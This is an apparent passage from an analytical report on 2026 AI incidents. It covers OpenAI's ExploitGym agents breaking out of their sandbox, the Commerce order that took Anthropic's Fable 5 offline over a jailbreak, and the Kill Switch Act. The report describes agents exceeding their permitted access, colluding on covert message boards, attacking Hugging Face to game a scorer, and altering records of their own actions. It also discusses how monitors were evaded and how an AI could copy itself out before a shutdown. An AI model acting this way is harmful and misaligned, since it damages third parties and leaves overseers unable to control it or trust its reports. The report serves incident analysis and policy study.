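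On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can exploit weaknesses in software, gained administrator control of Artifactory and created accounts for themselves. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym agents and recognized that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported.

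Detection and diagnosis worked fairly well on June 27. Responders had the right explanation within about a day of the takeover but did not judge it serious enough to stop the test, possibly because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to break into software, so a break-in during the test looks less strange than it would elsewhere.

### Why the clean-up lasted two days

By late on July 4, the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. Responders investigated on July 5 and found an unauthorized administrator account and programs that the agents had installed. They took the server offline the same day and canceled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. OpenAI also removed the shared password from new work, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and reported the flaw behind the takeover to Artifactory's developer. The rebuild also unintentionally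 erased the message board.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The new restrictions had blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6, but agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8. They were exchanging messages by about 17:00, and at about 23:00 one of them set up the board that most of the others would use.

The clean-up failed partly because the repairs covered only known weaknesses. The agents got back onto the internet through a separate, previously unknown flaw. Taking away the shared password also made no difference, because the new board worked differently. Agents put their messages in the names of folders, which according to Wijk and colleagues required only the minimal permissions needed to install software.

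The models had also changed since May, and a new server would not remove any habits they had already learned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company began training several research models in May and June by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. The first message board existed during this training. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that unauthorized communication had stayed about as common overall, but serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

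It is hard to say how much this training mattered. The agent that founded the main July board did not know of any earlier one. It spent about seven hours exploring Artifactory, concluded that its task was impossible, and then realized it could ask other agents for help. Some agents had separately started a smaller board about five hours earlier. Training may have made the models quick to think of such channels, as OpenAI believes, or any capable agent in that position might have thought of them. Either way, putting the same agents back to work with the same tools would probably have produced another board.

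The agents also went back to the same tasks. ExploitGym asks an agent to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by using one particular weakness in a program. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, so it had reason to keep looking for other ways to pass when a task was impossible.

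Other staff had seen the message board in May and June, but the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about it or understand why communication between agents mattered. They saw the problem as a compromised server, for which rebuilding is a sensible remedy. Someone who had known about the board might have watched for a new one, or asked why agents kept seeking one before allowing the tests to resume.

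The clean-up removed the whole board. The new one came from the models, and OpenAI itself supplied fresh copies of those when it restarted the tests, so the simple model of regrowth from a remnant does not fit this case. To eradicate the board, OpenAI would have had to change the models, the tasks or the environment enough that agents no longer looked for each other.

### The attack on Hugging Face

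Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had joined and posted more than 1,100 messages. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13. After the first three hours, the total number of participants doubled about every 26 hours on average, though this partly reflects OpenAI's launch of more agents on July 10 and 11. The agents also built on each other's work. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to assign work to many others.

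Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Much of the work on the board therefore went into trying to fool this scorer. Some agents suspected that Hugging Face, where many developers share models and datasets, might hold information about the scorer.

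On July 10 an agent found 14 working account keys in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on July 11 agents extracted internal passwords from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from running a single program on one server to having administrator-level control of several groups of servers. About 700 agents took part.

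According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users and took full control of at least one. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems, private network and internal messaging, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for attacks elsewhere. They did not compromise Modal's own platform.

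At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, but do not know what it was. Activity had therefore already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. The lockout cut off agents that were still trying to use their access, but it did not cause the whole decline.

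The agents reacted rather passively to the lockout. One noticed that a key no longer worked and thought about making a new one, then decided to wait. Another took the errors for an overloaded service and also waited. An AI trying to keep its access would have had good reason to arrange a second way in beforehand.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. This was much quicker than OpenAI's response, and Hugging Face did so without knowing whose agents were attacking it. It disclosed the attack on July 16. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face attributed it to autonomous AI agents. OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, but it still did not know they were its own when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer,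 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### The shutdown of July 19 to 29

Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. On July 13 they regained administrator control of Artifactory and left behind material that could be used to create new administrator credentials. On July 19 agents running on a different internal model found this material and used it to take control again. Wijk and colleagues also saw signs that a later group of agents had rediscovered the message board after July 13 and adopted practices from the first group.

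This regrowth had a different cause from the one on July 8, when the models recreated the board even though the server had been rebuilt and was clean. This time, a different model picked up what earlier agents had left on the server. Withdrawing the main model on July 13 would not have prevented this kind of regrowth.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. By 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Over the next two hours they took full control of one of the underlying machines and created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Much of the worst damage to OpenAI's own systems happened during that time.

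In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had kept in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, in which it had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. This led the two companies to realize they were probably investigating the same incident.

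OpenAI then took much broader measures than it had two weeks earlier. It blocked all ExploitGym runs, cut off outgoing network access from the research sandboxes and removed Artifactory from that environment. It also began rebuilding the compromised group of servers. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed that its models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

By July 23 staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down and that they had locked its weights, the files that make up a trained model. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. But on July 29 it found one more checkpoint from the same family (a version of a model saved during training) still handling a small amount of traffic, and shut it down too.

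OpenAI owned the machines, knew which models it was looking for and had the whole company working on the problem. It still didn't find the last running version until ten days after the alert, which was six days after staff had reported that everything was off.

OpenAI encrypted the main model's weights, moved them to restricted storage and removed the other copies it found. Keeping the weights helps investigators, but it means this part of the response contained the model rather than eradicating it. The model's habits may also survive elsewhere, since OpenAI found that some of its other models had occasionally learned to use improvised channels during training.

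### Delays to other training

OpenAI also paused or delayed work on models that had not attacked anyone. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26, more than five weeks after the alert. Many training and testing jobs for Astra, its next major model, were also waiting for more secure environments.

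OpenAI also had separate, preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety framework, and it presented the delays as a response to both this evidence and the attack. It is unclear how long OpenAI would have paused because of the attack alone.

OpenAI's response is some evidence against Buck Shlegeris's prediction that an AI company would not give up a valuable model after catching it misbehaving. OpenAI withdrew the main model within days, but it was a research prototype that few employees used and OpenAI had never planned to release. Delaying its largest training run was probably a bigger sacrifice, but the delay was temporary. OpenAI expected to resume the run once it had better safeguards and more evidence that the models were behaving well.

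OpenAI's August 26 account described no new attack by these agents. This is limited evidence of eradication, because the company had not restored the conditions in which the boards appeared. ExploitGym was still disabled, and other research was only slowly resuming. The July 8 regrowth came when testing restarted, so the return of the paused work will be a better test of the second reset. The July attack may also have been one of many lapses. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, California alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

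### How closely this resembles a takeover attempt

The agents were trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools examine 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and 97 of them showed interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The attack was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they already had.

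Agents with such a narrow aim are easier to catch. They generated so much activity that they crashed a server, and they wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning. At least 20% showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful alterations, all apparently small tests. The investigators found that the alterations were meant to fool the automated scorer. The agents often thought about how to get past automated security checks but rarely seemed concerned with hiding from people. An AI planning a takeover would care a great deal about hiding from people, so they might not get five chances to notice it.

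The two accounts differ on these alterations. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, whereas Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both can be true if the transcripts and the logs are separate records. Responders who depend on logs need to know which of their records an agent could have changed.

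The alarm also had to come from people, because none of the agents raised it. Many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Yet in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none did. This weakens the hope that some AIs would expose others.

Every agent ran on OpenAI's machines, even while controlling servers elsewhere, so OpenAI could stop all of them without asking another company or government. But its staff were facing something new and had no clear rules for it. The 54 days between the late-May sighting and the July 19 alert therefore reflect a lack of preparation more than a lack of power to act. A prepared company could act much faster, but it would not always own the machines the agents ran on.

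The outside investigation concentrated on July 7 to 13. It did not cover the notes in May, the later attack on OpenAI's systems or the quality of OpenAI's response. It also did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Cotra's more alarming reading of the incident is her own judgment and goes beyond what the joint report set out to test.

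The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze it. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The broad numbers are probably sound, since the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, but the findings about motives and concealment are less certain.

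### Thirty-minute alerts and other remedies

Several of OpenAI's remedies address the reasons the first clean-up failed. It is isolating sandboxes more strictly, removing shared services that agents could attack, and training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources. It is also writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. In OpenAI's early experiments, adding the instructions and software used in its public products made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, which suggests the behavior depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the tests.

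Of OpenAI's changes, a new alert system is the most relevant to response speed. It monitors models' reasoning and actions during training and testing, and OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

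The new rule would have changed the outcome on June 27 if the system had rated the activity as serious. The on-call staff knew that the alert was genuine but let the evaluation continue; under the rule, they would have had to pause it. On July 19, a pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come more than two hours before agents began reading the stored secrets.

OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is an easy test because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the same incident. The agents also stated their plans plainly in their reasoning, which a more careful AI might not do.

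The new rule still depends on people responding to the alert. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. This could cut a delay from hours to minutes, but only for activity the monitor flags as severe.

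## The government order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because it controlled the machines they ran on. A government usually has to make a company act. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers that evening, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

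The two products share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company had released both on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked requests likely to help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program in which selected organizations use such models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

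### From a warning to a shutdown

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. The White House learned of it when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

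An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It cited a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic did not comply. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. with a threat of criminal and civil penalties, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

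Anthropic therefore took less than five hours to carry out the order, and little more than a day passed between Jassy's warning and the shutdown. Footholds that double every three days would grow by roughly a quarter in a day, so a response this fast would leave very little time for them to grow.

However, officials had been worried for more than a day. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access to an earlier version of Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's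 own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

### An export license as an off switch

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler said the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

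US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered users in Paris, French engineers on work visas in San Francisco, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by turning the models off for everyone.

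Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have intended the order to take the models offline. According to a reporter's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the ban meant the company couldn't offer the model, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If so, a government with no explicit power to shut a model down got the same result by setting a condition the company could not meet.

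Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule that lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

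Both grounds are open to challenge. People use Fable 5 over the internet, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country.

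Commerce could respond that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a rival can collect many of the model's answers and train its own model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. Under export rules, giving a compiled program to a foreign national in the United States is not an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

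Lawyers differed on how serious these problems were. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible, though he wrote before the letter became public. He also argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) that Congress would need to set standards if the federal government meant to switch models on and off. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground."

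No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. A power of doubtful legality can still work in a short emergency, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually comply first and argue later. But a company confident of winning might immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, which could delay officials by days when they need to act quickly.

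### Whether the jailbreak justified the order

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously. Officials did not plan similar controls on other companies' models because they believed none had reached the level of Mythos.

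Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, which turned up a few minor, known weaknesses. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases.

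More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter in support of Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this particular jailbreak, but that does not fully address the government's broader concern about the hacking ability that the safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of that ability.

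In discussing COVID-19, Nate Soares worried that governments would see strong evidence and do little. In June 2026 officials acted on evidence that many experts considered weak, and they accepted considerable disruption to do so. This somewhat supports the idea that alarm leads to action, but the same officials might have been slower to act against a company they liked. The government's relations with Anthropic were already hostile. In February the government had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order.

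### What the shutdown cost and how it ended

Anthropic said the order recalled a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Security teams lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, which had been invited to join Glasswing, learned that it would no longer get access. Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) that European officials and other US allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

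In October, Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public listed the order among government actions that could recur and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

The shutdown could easily have been more disruptive. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so probably few organizations depended on it yet, and customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Withdrawing a model that businesses had relied on for two years, with no substitute available, would be a much harder decision.

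On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions and its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the scope of the controls and the list of approved organizations. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

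Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. It stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and compute for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One proposed criterion is how much a jailbreak lets the user do that existing tools don't. Amazon's technique would score low on that criterion if Anthropic's tests are right.

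It is unclear which of these steps satisfied Commerce. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that nobody had explained how Anthropic addressed the concern about foreign nationals, who regained access along with everyone else. Four members of Congress had asked Lutnick on June 18 what criteria he would use for lifting the order. Vague criteria would be dangerous with a misaligned AI, because companies and customers would press for access every day and officials could give in before anyone had removed the threat. Gruetzemacher warns about this mistake of lifting containment too early.

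The order also gave later requests more force. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. An informal request might therefore be enough to bring about the next shutdown.

### Why it was fast and what it left in place

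Officials knew which company to call. The models ran on servers controlled by Anthropic or a few large cloud providers, so engineers could cut off every customer without tracking down anyone's computer. Commerce already had a type of letter it could send the same day, and Anthropic obeyed the order, though it had refused an earlier request. Officials would lose most of these advantages against an AI with copies outside known data centers, or against a developer in a country unwilling to help.

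Even under these conditions, the shutdown covered only some uses of Anthropic's technology. Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed that they still had access to the earlier Mythos Preview, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*.

| Use or copy of a model | Position after June 12 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, for the public | Off until July 1 |
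| Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners | Off until June 26, then back for approved US institutions |
| Mythos Preview | Still available to at least some early users |
| Other Claude models | Still available |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for Anthropic's foreign staff | Barred, with an exemption for Mythos 5 from June 26 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for Anthropic's US citizens and permanent residents | Outside the order |
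| Stored weights | Outside the order, which did not require Anthropic to delete anything |

The order's scope was reasonable for the danger officials had in mind, which was people misusing the models. Hackers and foreign spies need access, so cutting it off stops them. The order would do much less about a misaligned AI inside the company. An order about foreign users does not stop American employees from running agents on the company's own work, so a hidden group of agents could have kept tampering with monitoring or with the training of the next model. To stop this, officials would have needed to order a halt to internal use and an inspection of other models the agents might have influenced.

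No one had to overcome resistance from the models, either. Nine hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the loss of access. An AI that wanted to stay running and could read its developer's internal messages would have had those nine hours to copy itself elsewhere or hide what it had done.

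## What laboratories and governments did after the July 2026 incident

The attack on Hugging Face was harder to respond to than the events of June 2026, when the US government needed only to make one company switch off two products. Other companies' models might behave the same way, so a lasting response could require competitors, and perhaps rival governments, to act together.

OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident on July 21. Two days later, members of Congress introduced a bill to let the government shut models down, and within a week more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked for a way to slow development. By early December, however, the bill was still in committee, the companies had not announced a joint slowdown, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models.

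The table separates statements and proposals from actions. None of the entries is an enacted law.

| Date in 2026 | Event | How far it had gone by early December |
|---|---|---|
| July 19 to late August | OpenAI stops its agents, locks away the main model and delays other training | Carried out; the training delays were temporary |
| July 23 | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed; in committee |
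| July 28 | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Said |
| Early September | G20 governments back a light-touch approach to AI rules | Agreed |
| September 3 | Five state legislators ask AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework | Said |
| September 25–26 | The United States and China announce a channel for AI incidents | Agreed; staffing and procedures unclear |
| October 4 | President Trump announces an AI task force | Announced |
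| Mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI | Carried out; investigation open |
| November | Anthropic and OpenAI release stronger models | Carried out |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Carried out; no judgment yet |
| November 30 | The British prime minister calls for a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI | Proposed for 2027 |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

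Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23. The July incident helped them publicize it but did not prompt them to write it. The posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*. The sponsors also cited the June order against Anthropic, in which they thought Commerce had used export law "awkwardly". The bill therefore met one of the conditions for a useful warning shot, which is that somebody already has a policy ready.

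The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write rules for large AI companies. Those companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down completely. The rules would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that sell access to such systems and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

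The department could issue an emergency order once it had determined that one of these incidents had occurred:

- An AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- An AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- An AI conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
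- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which an AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by getting into its own weights without permission.

The last of these is a much lower threshold than loss of control in the usual sense, so officials could act before a disaster.

The secretary of homeland security would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. It could be as mild as suspending one account. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but asking the department to reconsider would not pause the order. These provisions would give the department a clearer legal basis than Commerce had in June. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights, as OpenAI did with its main model, so the order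 would contain a dangerous model without destroying it.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. At the higher rate, a company that just met the revenue threshold would owe a year's covered revenue after 25 days. The largest developers earn far more, so the fines would be less of a threat to them.

The reporting deadline looks too long for a fast-growing threat. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and footholds that double every three days would grow 32-fold in that time. Homeland Security could act sooner only if it learned of the incident some other way.

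The bill also probably would not have covered the July attack. Every trigger applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers, and OpenAI had never released the main model. Government lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had broken out. But the draft leaves "other structured testing" undefined. The bill might apply more easily to the May message board, because the board arose partly during training.

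Some exclusion for tests is reasonable because developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in them and might test less if each result could bring a shutdown order. Congress could keep that protection and still cover tests in which an AI reaches systems outside the company. Homeland Security could not make this change alone, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and systems but not of an incident.

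The bill as written does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In an interview, Lieu called them "a difficult problem" because a developer cannot fix or recall a model that other people already have (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). An AI that had copied its own weights to strangers' computers would pose much the same problem.

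Some critics worried more about who would control the kill switch. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reports fears that an administration already hostile to Anthropic could use shutdown orders as a political weapon. Foreign customers also worried about US control. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch" over the models that other countries use.

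Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two other proposals from the same week. A bipartisan House bill would require independent security audits, and a plan from Senator Mark Warner, which he proposed before OpenAI's disclosure, would have the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before release. None of these measures would pause development, and Lieu said of his own bill, "We don't slow down how they build their models."

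Congress had passed few laws on AI in recent years. On August 3, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images posted without consent.

In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise it will lapse in early January and he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls. One obstacle to any federal AI law is disagreement over whether it should override state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing the most advanced AI, would have barred states from adding their own requirements on audits and incident reports, while Lieu wants states to be free to go further.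 In a November 19 summary, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors moved toward Lieu's position, but Broadband Breakfast noted that revised text had not followed.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the problem of going first

On July 28, a group of 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as companies automate AI development.

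The signers were asking for the ability to slow down later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". This probably explains much of the support, since people who think a slowdown would be premature and people who think it is overdue can both want the option.

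Willison recorded 1,324 signers by early August. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A tally reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* put the signers at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and include many people who do no research, so these percentages are a poor measure of opinion among researchers.

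Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which did not commit the company to any action in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

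Nate Soares, who had doubted that warning shots would change much, thought the wording was too soft. He approved of the admission that society might need to buy time. But he objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's escaped test models or the end of humanity, and that security measures would be useless against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and had allowed so many senior people to sign.

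The prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline is a standard problem in game theory. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows alone loses ground and may not make the world any safer. If each company therefore races regardless of what the others do, they all get an outcome they like less. An agreement can help only if each company can check that the others are keeping to it, which is why the signers asked for technical tools as well as political ones. One signer from OpenAI pointed out that competitors who agree to limit their work may also face antitrust problems.

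On September 3, five state legislators who had led the passage of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). It called on all leading AI laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for Washington. The companies would negotiate the framework together, and outsiders would verify it. The legislators called the recent incidents a warning shot. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, and they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

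The employees were therefore asking Washington to act first, while the legislators were asking the companies to do so. In the same week, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, instead said after an event with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "every single company" had to develop AI safely itself, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

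Calls for a slowdown predate the incident. On July 9, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 (covered in Axios' *First look*, 2026). The incident seems to have changed some minds. thezvi had opposed forcing companies to slow down in 2026, but wrote after the attack that OpenAI in particular might need to stop and deal with severe misalignment.

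### The White House, regulators and courts

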